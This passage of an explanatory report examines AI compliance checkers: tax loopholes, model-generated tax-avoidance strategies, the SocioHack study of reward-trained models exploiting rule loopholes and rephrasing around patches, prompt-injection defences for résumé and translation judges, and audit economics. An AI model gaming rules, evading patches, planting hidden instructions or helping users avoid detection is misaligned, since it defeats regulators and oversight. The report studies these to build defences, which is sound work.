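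Suppose 100 unlawful adverts fail, their owners redraft them, and 80 then pass. The experts might find that 70 of those 80 are now lawful, or only 20. In the first case the feedback is working, although the checker has passed 10 unlawful adverts. In the second it has passed 60. The checker's own records would show an 80% pass rate in both cases.

The operator should also record how many drafts each approval took, to see whether errors rise with the number of attempts as they did in mathematics. The experts need the facts as well as the text. If the lending platform changes "Every loan secured on UK property" to "Half of our loans are secured on UK property", only someone with the loan book can confirm that the new claim is true.

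## Can models find submissions that obey the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose?

Language models have found many known loopholes in simulated rule systems and at least one tax strategy that seems to be new. No plan from either experiment went before a regulator or a court, so the results don't show whether any would succeed.

A *loophole* is an action that a rule's wording permits but that defeats the rule's purpose. Suppose, contrary to the real FCA rules, that only adverts stating a rate of return needed the risk warning. The lending platform could then delete "9% a year" and drop the warning. Unless another law prohibited the advert, it would be lawful and a checker should approve it.

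Now suppose the platform buys one field and pledges a tiny share of it against each loan. "Every loan secured on UK property" becomes literally true, but the advert still misleads because the security is nearly worthless. If the platform instead leaves half its loans unsecured and runs the same advert, it is making a false claim in compliant wording, not exploiting a loophole.

### When a court looks past the wording

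US tax law has an explicit test for arrangements that satisfy little more than the wording of the law. In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), the Tenth Circuit applied this test to a telecommunications company's plan, code-named Project Soy, to avoid tax on a $2.4 billion gain.

Liberty Global's plan relied on a mismatch in a 2017 tax act. The act could treat a foreign company as US-controlled by attributing its ownership to an American company, but it taxed the foreign company's earnings only if a US shareholder actually held the company on the last day of the year. Over four days in December 2018, Liberty Global used three internal steps to create $4.8 billion of artificial earnings in a Belgian subsidiary. In the fourth step, an affiliate sold the subsidiary to the group's British parent. The artificial earnings let Liberty Global treat its gain as a dividend and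 deduct all of it. Because the sale came before the last day of the year, the earnings were not taxed either.

On appeal, the government did not dispute that Project Soy complied mechanically with the tax code. The court refused the deduction anyway, under the *economic substance doctrine*, which judges developed and Congress put into statute in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if both of these are true:

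- it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the tax effects
- the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from the tax effects

Liberty Global had admitted that the first three steps met neither condition. The courts therefore disregarded them, which left the gain taxable.

The idea is much older than the statute. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court disregarded a corporate reorganisation that met the terms of the tax code, because it was not the kind of transaction the provision was meant to cover. A related doctrine, *substance over form*, lets courts treat a transaction according to what it does rather than what the parties call it.

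Sometimes an empty transaction is lawful. The Tenth Circuit contrasted Project Soy with *Summa Holdings* (2017), in which another appeals court upheld the use of a special type of company for exporters. Congress had explicitly allowed such companies to carry out transactions with no economic substance to deliver a tax benefit. A checker that rejected every transaction without a business purpose would wrongly reject the arrangement in *Summa Holdings*.

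Judges also disagree about when to apply the doctrine. In dissent, Judge Eid argued that courts must first decide whether it is relevant by looking at how earlier courts used it. She wrote that asking only what Congress intended gives the government a "blank check". Three of twelve judges voted to rehear the case, according to the Tenth Circuit's August order in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). The US Tax Court has also required a separate decision on relevance. So even an expert building a test for a checker might not know how to label a similar plan.

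Project Soy would be hard for a checker to catch for two reasons. The court judged the project as a whole, but some steps might have been ordinary business on their own, so a checker that reviewed each step separately could approve them all. The evidence of purpose also came from internal documents and admissions in the lawsuit, which a company would be unlikely to attach to its tax return.

### Whether models take purpose into account

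Models consider a rule's purpose when told what it is. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked people and models whether someone had broken an everyday rule. In one example, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from bothering customers. A blind customer with a well-trained guide dog breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose, while a customer with a badly behaved monkey obeys the wording but defeats the purpose.

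In a comparison of 115 people and four models, both the wording and the purpose of a rule affected the verdicts. This held for new stories written after the models' training data ended, so the models weren't just repeating published answers. Both people and models gave the wording slightly less weight in the new stories than in the old ones. In a separate experiment, more reasoning effort made no detectable difference for most models, but it led GPT-OSS and Claude Sonnet 5 to give the purpose more weight.

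The restaurant's purpose can be stated in one sentence, and the prompt included it. A court may need many pages to work out the purpose of a tax provision, and a checker's instructions may contain only the provision.

In Posner and Saran's car-accident experiment, GPT-5 always followed the formal law. They warn that such formalism could endanger the rule of law, because they think judges help the law develop when they depart from its letter for the sake of justice. Formalism is less of a problem in tax avoidance, where the economic substance test is itself part of the formal law and an operator can include it in the checker's instructions.

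### Shelter Check

In December 2022, Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed Shelter Check, an AI system that would search tax law for avoidance strategies. The aim is for researchers, Congress, courts and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to find the strategies before tax advisers do, according to *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023).

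Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested whether models could identify tax strategies that obey the letter of the law and defeat its purpose. They reconstructed 36 known strategies, 29 of them from the IRS's public list of abusive and similar transactions. Reconstructing each one took at least nine hours of expert work, because public descriptions leave out details needed to carry out the strategy.

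For each strategy, the models received the legal texts behind it, the background facts, the steps and the goal, such as claiming an artificial loss. They judged the strategy by two standards. A *viable* strategy has a reasonable legal basis, which may protect a taxpayer who discloses it from penalties. A *correct* one works under the law. The researchers also made a broken version of each strategy by replacing one step so that it could not reach its goal. The table shows how many of the 36 each model accepted.

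| Model | Original: viable | Original: correct | Broken: viable | Broken: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 | 26 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 31 | 14 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 26 | 31 | 11 |

No expert would have called any of the broken strategies viable. The researchers rewrote the broken steps until the three stronger models rejected them all as incorrect, so the zeros in the last column are not evidence of accuracy. On earlier versions, the models had kept assuming extra facts that would make a failing strategy work. An operator should therefore ask whether a submission complies rather than whether it could comply.

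The models called 22 to 31 of the original strategies correct, although most came from the IRS's list. The models weren't necessarily wrong, since the prompts contained the provisions each strategy relied on. The test can't show whether a model would think of a doctrine that defeats the strategy without being given it.

The researchers also had two models from 2024 devise strategies from the same legal texts, facts and goals. A tax expert found that 11 of o1-preview's 36 strategies worked, as did 7 of Claude 3.5's. In one of o1-preview's strategies, which appears to be new, a fund makes two offsetting bets and sells the losing one while the taxpayer owns most of the fund. Other investors then put in money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share, before the fund sells the winning bet. If each bet moved by $1 million and the taxpayer's share fell from 80% to 20%, the taxpayer would report $800,000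 of the loss but only $200,000 of the gain. The expert judged this strategy only against the legal texts in the prompt, so a court might still reject it for lack of economic substance.

Models were much worse at picking out the strategies that worked. The rank correlation between their grades and the expert's was 0.48 for o3 and Gemini and 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Claude graded half of the strategies higher than the expert did. Newer models would probably do better at both tasks. A firm can still use a model that produces many bad ideas if its own advisers can spot the good one, but a checker has to judge every submission it receives.

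Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave the IRS all 36 strategies but published only five, partly to keep others from using the set to help taxpayers avoid tax.

### SocioHack

A model can also find loopholes when nobody asks for them. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of them, the researchers took real rules, removed the amendments that had closed loopholes, and kept those amendments as the answer key. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes to invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

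In one of the historical systems, the model plans a trip for an airline passenger. It earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points if the passenger arrives, while the airline can penalise passengers who break its terms. Training then runs in a loop:

1. The model in training, Qwen3-30B, reads the rules and the scoring system and writes six plans. Its instructions ask for a high score and don't mention loopholes.
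2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulates the outcome. It matches each plan to a list of possible actions, applies fixed rules about their effects, and calculates a score. The first model never sees the list or the rules about effects.
3. The software turns each successful loophole into a *patch*, a new rule that forbids it, and adds the patch to the next prompt.
4. Reinforcement learning, the method that also trained R³, adjusts the first model to earn higher rewards.

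A plan that breaks a patch, or that the software can't read, earns nothing. Any other plan earns

*R* = *η* + *q*,

where *η* is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, and *q*, between 0 and 1, is its rank among the round's valid plans. A loophole that paid off in one round is therefore worthless in the next, which pushes the model to look for another. The loop ran for ten rounds, so each system received 60 plans.

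Gemini 3 Flash then compared the plans with the answer key. In the table, recall is the share of known loopholes that at least one plan exploited, and precision is the share of plans that exploited a known loophole. The other methods were allowed the same number of plans but did not train the model.

| Method | Historical: recall (%) | Historical: precision (%) | Planted: recall (%) | Invented worlds: recall (%) |
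|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling all plans at once | 53.75 | 84.34 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Prompting again after each patch | 42.81 | 79.32 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Combining and varying the best plans | 53.44 | 78.73 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Training on rewards | 61.25 | 90.85 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that training on rewards recovered 61.25% of the historical loopholes. But the untrained model found 53.75% by writing many plans aimed at a high score, and it beat the trained model in the invented worlds. The 7.5-point gain is also uncertain, because changes to the training settings moved recall between 30% and 60% with no clear pattern in the system based on US insider-trading rules.

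A model trained only on the historical systems beat models trained directly on the planted and invented ones by more than 15 points, which is better evidence that training taught it something general. Four other open-weight models also recovered 46% to 52% of the historical loopholes after training.

The researchers' own example of a discovery is an airline plan that matched nine of the ten amendments in the answer key. It suggested "hidden city" tickets, where the passenger books a cheaper ticket to a farther destination and gets off at the connecting airport. It also advised taking only carry-on luggage and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings. The advice about accounts helps passengers avoid getting caught, so that part of the plan is closer to hiding a breach than to using a lawful loophole.

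### Checks on the judge and the simulator

To check the judge, two people independently labelled 100 pairs, each with a plan and an amendment. They agreed on 83, and a third person settled the rest. The judge agreed with the final labels on 93. In three of its seven errors, it counted a plan as exploiting a loophole when the plan did what the amendment required, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes. In the other four, it missed a real match.

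Eight people also checked whether the simulator had correctly identified the actions called for in 64 plans. They accepted 89.8% of its interpretations overall, and 85.9% of those that recorded at least one action. They did not assess whether the simulated consequences were realistic.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned the simulator's quirks instead of the weaknesses in the rules, by showing it 441 pairs of plans and asking which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. This is only weak evidence that it hadn't learned the quirks, because training can make a model exploit a scorer without enabling it to predict the scores when asked.

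### From simulated rules to real ones

The training data may have described many of the historical loopholes, along with the amendments that closed them. In the drug patent system, the model first found a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013. It then found others that pending bills would close. Liu and colleagues present this as the model repeating history and then going beyond it, but people had debated the pending reforms in public, so the model could have read about those too.

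Memory probably doesn't explain all of the results, since the model also found about half of the loopholes in the invented worlds. But those loopholes were still partly familiar, because the researchers built them from ten well-known types, such as people clustering just below a threshold.

Matching a later amendment also doesn't show that the plan was lawful before the amendment. For example, the US Treasury issued a regulation to close the gap that Project Soy used. A district court found the regulation invalid because the Treasury had skipped the required public consultation, but the company still lost under the economic substance doctrine. Project Soy would nevertheless count as a recovered loophole in a test like SocioHack.

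Real feedback is also much slower than feedback in SocioHack, where the model got a score for every plan in every round. Liberty Global carried out its plan in 2018 and lost its appeal in 2026. A firm could train against its own simulator, but the plans would be only as good as the simulator's predictions of what regulators do. A fast automated checker would remove much of the delay, though its verdicts may differ from a court's.

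### A checker asked to spot loopholes

The untrained model often refused when Liu and colleagues told it to hack the system and find a loophole, but almost never when they asked for a high score instead, even though it still produced plans that exploited loopholes. Refusals therefore do little to stop a submitter who describes the task as getting the best outcome under the rules.

The researchers also asked the model to review the loopholes it had found during training. On average, it flagged 37% of them as exploitable and missed the rest, with large differences between areas. This rate doesn't measure how well the model separates loopholes from honest plans, since a model that flagged 37% of everything would score the same. A stronger checker might do better than a mid-sized model reviewing its own work.

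Real submissions could be harder to judge in one respect, because the plans in SocioHack openly describe the intended gain. The model was fairly reliable when a plan raised an explicit legal or ethical issue. It did worst on procedural ambiguities and on gaps between institutions, and Project Soy used a gap between two parts of the tax code.

Adding each discovered trick to the checker's instructions would help only to a limited extent. In five systems, the researchers extended training to 100 rounds and kept adding patches, and the model found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes per system. Its best scores mostly came early, but later plans often kept the same mechanism and adopted the language of the patches. Many patches had banned the visible result without fixing the weakness that produced it. Making the penalties 20 times larger delayed the first discovery, but the model could still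 find most of the historical loopholes.

### Searching a draft rule for gaps

Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators run the same kind of search on a proposed rule before it takes effect and have experts check the results. This is a better use of an unreliable model than having it approve submissions, because a false alarm only wastes an expert's time. But the search can't show that a draft is safe, because it misses half of the planted loopholes.

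*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, 2025) instead uses simulated taxpayers to explore what a computer-coded version of the law allows, and treats unusually profitable sequences of actions as possible avoidance. The search follows the coded rules exactly, but someone must first translate the law into code, which Blair-Stanek and colleagues describe as costly.

A language model can read the law directly, without the translation. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), Llama 3.3 flagged 312 ambiguities in 20 much-debated Greek laws. When the researchers repeated the search three times on five of the laws, the share of ambiguities in each category varied by no more than about three percentage points, so the results were consistent, though not necessarily accurate. The most common category was vague wording, such as "exceptional circumstances", which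 legislators often use deliberately to leave room for judgment.

Once a search finds a real gap, the drafter must decide how to close it. Suppose a regulator plans to let platforms call a loan "secured" if any property backs it, and a model points out that a worthless field would qualify. The regulator could require property worth at least half the loan, which is easy to check but encourages inflated valuations. Or it could require "adequate" security, which would cover tricks nobody has thought of yet. A congressional report quoted by the Tenth Circuit supports such standards because no set of rules can settle every transaction in advance. However, an open standard creates the uncertainty that Judge Eid objects to, and a compliance checker would have to apply the kind of rule on which its verdicts are least consistent.

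## Which safeguards reduce wrongful approvals, and what do they cost?

Redrafting a rule can close a loophole, but it won't help when a checker misreads an unlawful submission or accepts a false one as true. To reduce those errors, the operator has to change how it checks submissions or what a submitter risks by lying. Most safeguards also delay or reject some lawful submissions.

### Keeping hidden instructions away from the model

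A hidden instruction works only if the software gives the model text that a human reader can't see. An operator can therefore block hidden instructions by giving the model only the text visible on the page, which places almost no burden on honest firms.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tested this with three other measures on 104 invented résumés, 72 of which contained instructions to the screening model. One removes invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets. Another deletes sentences that resemble instructions. The third, *channel separation*, puts the résumé between markers that the applicant can't reproduce and tells the model never to follow instructions between them.

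| Safeguards in use | Manipulations that still worked (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Deleting instructions only | 61.1 |
| Keeping visible text only | 33.3 |
| All three filters, no separation | 16.7 |
| Channel separation only | 0 |
| All four | 0 |

The zeros are much weaker evidence than they look, because the screener was a simple program, not a language model. Barach wrote it to follow instructions outside the markers and ignore those inside, so separation was almost certain to work. Barach acknowledges that a real model would respect the markers only partly.

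*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight defences for language models that judged translations. Some translations were deliberately poor and contained text meant to raise their scores. Without a defence, the manipulation worked 59.7% of the time.

| Defence | Manipulation still worked (%) | Honest judging preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Break words into unusual fragments | 16.8 | 29.7 |
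| Block improbable text, checked passage by passage | 21.7 | 40.0 |
| Ask a model to detect manipulation | 27.3 | 66.7 |
| Block improbable text, checked as a whole | 27.7 | 43.3 |
| Structured format with reserved markers | 59.8 | 84.1 |
| Put markers around the submission | 61.1 | 93.4 |
| Warn the model about manipulation | 61.8 | 93.0 |
| Repeat the instructions after the submission | 63.8 | 92.2 |

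The last column gives the share of honest translations that the three text-blocking defences let through. For the other defences, it measures how well they preserved the judge's normal scores. The structured format had a higher starting point, 66.3%, so its result is a slight improvement.

Markers, warnings and repeated instructions made no useful difference. Barach expects separation to beat filtering on real models too, but in this test the filters helped far more and also did far more damage. The best compromise was the model used to detect manipulation, which blocked a third of the honest translations. At that rate, it would block more than 3,000 of the 9,500 lawful submissions in the earlier example. The rate varied widely between languages, and nobody has measured it on adverts.

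These figures may overstate how often a compliance verdict would change, because when a judge scores one answer at a time, Li and colleagues count any undeserved rise in the score, however small, as a successful manipulation. On the other hand, nobody in their tests tailored the manipulation to the defence, as a determined submitter would.

Rewording the judge's instructions greatly changed how often it failed, at no running cost. Li and colleagues searched for a better prompt and found one that tells the judge to write its own translation before comparing two others. Compared with their starting prompt, it reduced Mistral-7B's average failure rate under three kinds of manipulation from 61.7% to 17.5%, but raised the rate for OpenChat-3.5, the model used in the search, from 2.1% to 6.1%. An operator would have to test such a prompt on its own model.

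Looking for hidden text is more promising than looking for commands. Barach's detector flagged 68 of the 72 manipulated résumés and none of the 32 clean ones. The four it missed had visible instructions. It flags hidden text regardless of content, so it would also catch the hidden qualifications that most applicants in the hireEZ study preferred. But because the test included only 32 clean résumés, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 11%. The detector also can't yet read PDF or word-processor files. Barach recommends having a person review flagged documents, because odd formatting often comes from an innocent template.

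### Adding a second model

A second model can catch the first one's mistake unless it makes the same mistake. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models share mistakes. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The study used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer for each of 1,000 pairs. All nine models misjudged 51 pairs, whereas less than one would be expected if their mistakes were independent.

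Kohli expresses this overlap as a number of effective votes,

*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*],

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, *n*ₑ is about 2.2. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although an operator would have to know beforehand which model that was. People disagreed about many of these sentence pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

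Choosing the second model from another developer helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judging set-ups to check product data for online shops, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By Kohli's formula, two judges count as about 1.3 independent votes if they come from the same family and 1.5 if they don't. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), however, ten judges counted as only 3.5 independent ones, and model family alone did not explain which errors they shared.

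Suppose that, in the example of 10,000 submissions, an operator adds a second checker with the same error rates, and the two checkers' errors have a correlation *ρ* of 0.34. With a false approval rate *a* of 10%, the chance that both approve an unlawful submission is *a*² + *ρa*(1 − *a*), or about 4.1%. If the errors were independent, the chance would be 1%.

| | One checker | Both must approve | Disagreements go to a person |
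|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful submissions approved by software | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Lawful submissions refused by software | 475 | 773 | 177 |
| Submissions sent to a person | 0 | 0 | 655 |

Requiring both approvals stops 30 more unlawful submissions but also refuses about 300 more lawful ones. Sending disagreements to a person avoids this tradeoff, but only if the operator can pay for 655 reviews and the reviewers decide well.

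The second model also has to judge without seeing the first one's verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening can change a judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence itself. Telling judges to ignore such claims can also remove helpful corrections.

### Letting conventional software apply the rule

A *rule engine* is conventional software that applies a coded version of the law, so it never skips an exception. Simpson and colleagues, whose company sells one, compared it with three leading models on 949 cases from nine LegalBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded the facts from each text, and the engine then applied the rule to them.

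| Tasks | Cases | Engine (%) | Sonnet 4.6 (%) | Opus 4.7 (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three chosen because their rules have several parts | 99 | 97.0 | 75.8 | 88.9 | 89.9 |
| Six picked at random | 850 | 94.6 | 93.6 | 93.1 | 59.5 |

The engine does much better on rules with several parts, but its developers had seen those test cases while building it. On the random tasks, its lead of about one point over the two Claude models could be due to chance. GPT-5.4's low score on those tasks comes largely from the prompt layout that made it answer "yes" to nearly everything.

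Of the engine's 49 errors, 46 were on the random tasks, where the rule is so simple that the answer depends almost entirely on how the model reads the text. That reading is also the step a dishonest submitter can influence. If Sonnet reads the lending platform's advert and records "all loans secured: yes", the engine will apply its rule correctly to a false fact. The coded rule can also be wrong. In Simpson and colleagues' system, a language model drafts the code, and no independent lawyer has compared the result with the law. An error in the code would affect every submitter in the same position, though an operator could find it by testing and fix it once.

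So an engine suits thresholds, nested exemptions and prescribed warnings, but it can't settle whether an advert is misleading.

### Cheap checks that come first

To save money, an operator might use a *cascade*, in which a cheap check settles the easy submissions and only the doubtful ones go to a language model. In Sarkar's cascade for Principle-Bench, a keyword counter scored each promotion from 0 to 1, and the model judged only those between 0.4 and 0.6. On ordinary promotions, the cascade was right 80% of the time, compared with 85% for the model alone.

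The cascade got 0% of gamed promotions right under the "fair, clear and not misleading" standard. The added phrases caused the keyword counter to misjudge them all without passing any to the model, which got 92% right on its own. The cascade's saving was also small, since 89% of ordinary promotions went to the model anyway.

The cascade failed because its weakest part, the initial check, could approve submissions. An operator can limit that check to refusing submissions or passing them to the model, so a submitter who games it still has to get past the model. This requires more model calls, and the initial check may wrongly refuse some lawful submissions.

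### Evidence for the decisive facts

When a verdict depends on something the advert can't prove, like the security behind the lending platform's loans, the operator can demand documents or check a record the submitter doesn't write, such as a land register.

California requires companies that buy unpaid debts to file evidence before they can win a *default judgment*, which a court can grant when the debtor doesn't respond. Defendants respond in 6% of debt collection cases in Los Angeles, so the court usually hears only one side, as a compliance checker does. State law therefore requires the company to file a copy of the contract or an account statement, along with a declaration signed under penalty of perjury by someone who knows the records. Evidence must also support the balance, the date of the last payment and each change in the debt's ownership.

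*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. About 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a claim filed too late, and 10% should have produced a smaller award. Yet every file contained the sworn declaration and proof that the debtor had agreed to the debt. Court staff had about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements in files that averaged 55 pages. Requiring documents therefore achieves little unless someone compares them with the claims.

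Language models can do much of that comparison, but they would still be relying on the submitter's documents. A forged loan agreement would pass, so an outside record is better where one exists. Honest firms have to gather the same paperwork as dishonest ones, and the burden will be greatest for small firms. An operator can limit this burden by asking only about claims that would change the verdict. It would ask the lending platform for proof of security for a random sample of its loans rather than a file on every borrower.

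### Do reviewers correct the model or defer to it?

Referring uncertain cases to people works only if the checker's stated confidence matches how often it is right. On ordinary promotions, the confidence levels given by the main judge in Principle-Bench were off by an average of 22 to 27 percentage points. Sarkar cut this error to between 4 and 10 points by rescaling the levels using 20 labelled promotions. Good calibration on ordinary material still won't catch every gamed submission, because gaming can lead a checker to give wrong answers with high confidence.

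Evidence is mixed on what happens once a case reaches a person. Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students to review debt files and gave half of them an assistant built on GPT-4.1, which recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the supporting passages. The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster. They wrongly accepted 18% of cases that deserved outright refusal, compared with 27% for unassisted students, and wrongly rejected 9% of the other cases, compared with 18%. Only 11 reviews involved a case that deserved outright refusal, so the difference in wrongful acceptances rests on a single case. The assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unassisted students had avoided.

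People did worse when the advice contained less that they could check. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers questions about food benefits, some with suggestions presented as coming from a chatbot. On the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. The caseworkers also ignored some good advice, answering only 65% of hard questions correctly even when every suggestion was correct.

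Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

Wrongful refusals may be especially likely to survive review. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* describes a study in which more than 1,300 teachers in Greece reviewed student work that had been given deliberately wrong scores. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports that when a score was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks stayed 22% further from the fair mark if the score was labelled as coming from AI rather than a person. Someone reviewing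 a refused advert might likewise be too reluctant to overturn the refusal.

Agreement rates don't show whether a reviewer is paying attention. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a trial in which judges followed the algorithm's recommendation 70% of the time, which could be too often or not often enough. It also describes judges who beat an algorithm, apparently by making better use of information it lacked. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field trial with 4,681 participants in which child protection workers received an algorithm's risk estimates. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the workers didn't follow the estimates mechanically. A compliance reviewer who has the loan book is therefore likely to add more than one who only rereads the advert.

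The operator can also design the review so that reviewers are less likely to defer to the model. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people rely less on bad advice if they decide before seeing it, and that explanations help when checking them is easier than doing the task alone. Participants in a 2,784-person experiment, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. If accepting the model's verdict takes one click and overturning it takes a written memo, reviewers will leave many wrong verdicts in place.

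### Reasons, appeals and repeated attempts

Honest submitters need reasons to fix or challenge a refusal, but the operator can choose reasons that are less useful for gaming the judge. Asking for a missing fact usually reveals less than criticising a phrase. An honest platform asked to "show that every loan is secured" knows exactly what to send, while a submitter told that "the word *every* is too strong" may just swap in a synonym. The operator can also withhold numerical scores, which submitters could use to check whether each edit had helped.

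An appeal should go to a person who judges the submission before seeing the checker's verdict. Honest firms can then get a wrongful rejection overturned even if the checker would repeat its mistake. But appeals do not reduce wrongful approvals.

Limits on attempts work best after the second refusal. In the earlier example of repeated drafts, most of the submissions that passed on the second attempt were lawful, so banning second attempts would mostly hurt honest firms. After two refusals, 429 submitters remained, and only 24 had lawful content. The operator could send all 429 to a human reviewer instead of allowing another automatic check. With a real checker, more than 24 would probably be lawful, which is a good reason to refer these cases rather than reject them.

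Such limits work only if the operator can recognise a returning submitter. They also can't stop a firm from practising on a similar model of its own.

### Random audits and fines

The operator can find wrongful approvals by investigating a random sample of approved submissions, including the facts behind the text. These audits also reduce what a dishonest submitter can expect to gain.

Suppose an unlawful advert is worth *G* to the submitter, who loses that gain and pays a fine *F* if the operator detects the breach. With a chance of detection *p*, the submitter's average return is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF*. This is negative when

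*p* > *G* / (*G* + *F*).

If a submitter gains 10,000 from a breach but loses that gain and pays a 100,000 fine when caught, the chance of detection must exceed 10,000/110,000, or 9.1%, to make the breach unprofitable on average. If an audit catches 70% of the breaches it examines, the operator must audit more than 9.1%/0.7, or about 13%, of approvals.

In the example of 10,000 submissions, the checker approves 9,025 lawful and 50 unlawful ones on the first attempt. Auditing 13% of these approvals would take about 1,180 investigations and catch only 4 or 5 of the unlawful ones. If each investigation took 14 minutes, the time each of Worledge and colleagues' auditors spent on a debt file, the audits would take about 275 hours. Catching so few hardly justifies that much work, so the audits must be justified by the breaches they deter and by what they measure. If gaming raised the number of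 unlawful approvals from 50 to 300, the same audit rate would catch about 27, and the operator would see an increase that the falling number of refusals had hidden.

Audits can also lead to false accusations. If they wrongly find a breach in 1% of the lawful submissions examined, about 12 innocent firms are accused alongside the 4 or 5 guilty ones. A fine of 100,000 therefore can't be automatic. The firm needs a hearing, and the operator has to distinguish deceit from an honest mistake. Firms selected for audit also have to produce their records, even if nobody accuses them.

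The formula assumes that submitters know the odds and care only about average returns. A cautious firm, or one that could lose its licence, may need less deterrence, while a firm that expects a larger gain needs more. If the gain is also 100,000, the chance of detection must exceed 50%, so a fixed fine does little to deter the most profitable breaches. By the same formula, a fine of 10% of the amount claimed, like the one in Parauapebas, would deter a party certain of winning by deceit only if the chance of detection exceeded 91%.

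The operator can run fewer audits by targeting some at risky approvals, such as those that took several attempts. It still needs to choose others at random, because a submitter who knows what triggers a targeted audit can avoid it.

### Submitters who can't be traced or fined

A fine deters only to the extent that the operator can collect it. In the table, the gain is fixed at 10,000 and the audit's catch rate at 70%.

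| Fine the operator can collect | Detection must exceed | Approvals to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.1% | 13% |
| 50,000 | 16.7% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 71% |
| Nothing | 100% | Impossible |

If the collectable fine is below about 4,300, even auditing every approval isn't enough to deter cheating. A seller who uses a false name and closes the website after a week is in the bottom row, or worse, because the money may be gone before the audit starts. If it is, detection costs the seller nothing, and audits are useful only for taking down adverts and estimating how many others got through.

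For such submitters, the operator has to act before publication. It can verify who they are, have a person review their first few adverts, or hold back the customers' payments until an audit is possible. It can also require a deposit, which works like a fine collected in advance. A deposit of 50,000 would lower the necessary audit rate to 24%, but an honest new lender may not have that much to set aside.

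## How should a compliance checker be tested?

A test is useful only if its results could stop the operator from launching the checker. So before seeing any results, the operator should write down what the checker will be used for and how many errors of each kind are acceptable.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance for drug companies that submit evidence produced with AI has a similar first stage. The company states what question the model helps to answer and what role the model plays. It then rates the risk by how much the decision depends on the model and how harmful a wrong decision would be. In one example, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect, so the risk is high. A model that checks how full medicine vials are is rated medium risk because staff also measure a sample from each batch. By the same reasoning,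 a compliance checker whose approvals nobody reads needs stricter limits than one that advises a reviewer.

### Labels from people who know the facts

The next step is to establish the ground truth. Decided cases carry legal authority, but they leave out breaches that nobody caught, and the model's training data may include their outcomes. For a standard such as "not misleading", the operator should also have at least three experts label each item independently and without seeing the checker's verdict. The experts also need the firm's records. Without the loan book, they could label the lending platform's false advert as lawful, and the test would then count the checker's false approval as correct.

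The operator should report how often the experts disagreed, and give the checker's error rates separately for the items they disagreed on. Leaving those items out, as in the main German hate-speech test, probably makes a checker look more accurate than it will be in use. In its draft, the FDA similarly asks companies to describe how they obtained the correct answers and how well that method performs.

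The scoring software also needs checking. Simpson and colleagues first reported that GPT-5.3 got 27% of 11 nested-exception cases right. Their software had cut off some answers before the model gave a verdict and counted them as errors, and the corrected figure was 64%. In Principle-Bench, the judge's output was unreadable for 7% to 16% of the ordinary promotions, and Sarkar left those out of the scores. A live checker has to handle every submission, so if its software would publish an advert after an unreadable verdict, the test should count that as an approval.

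### When one model writes, submits and judges

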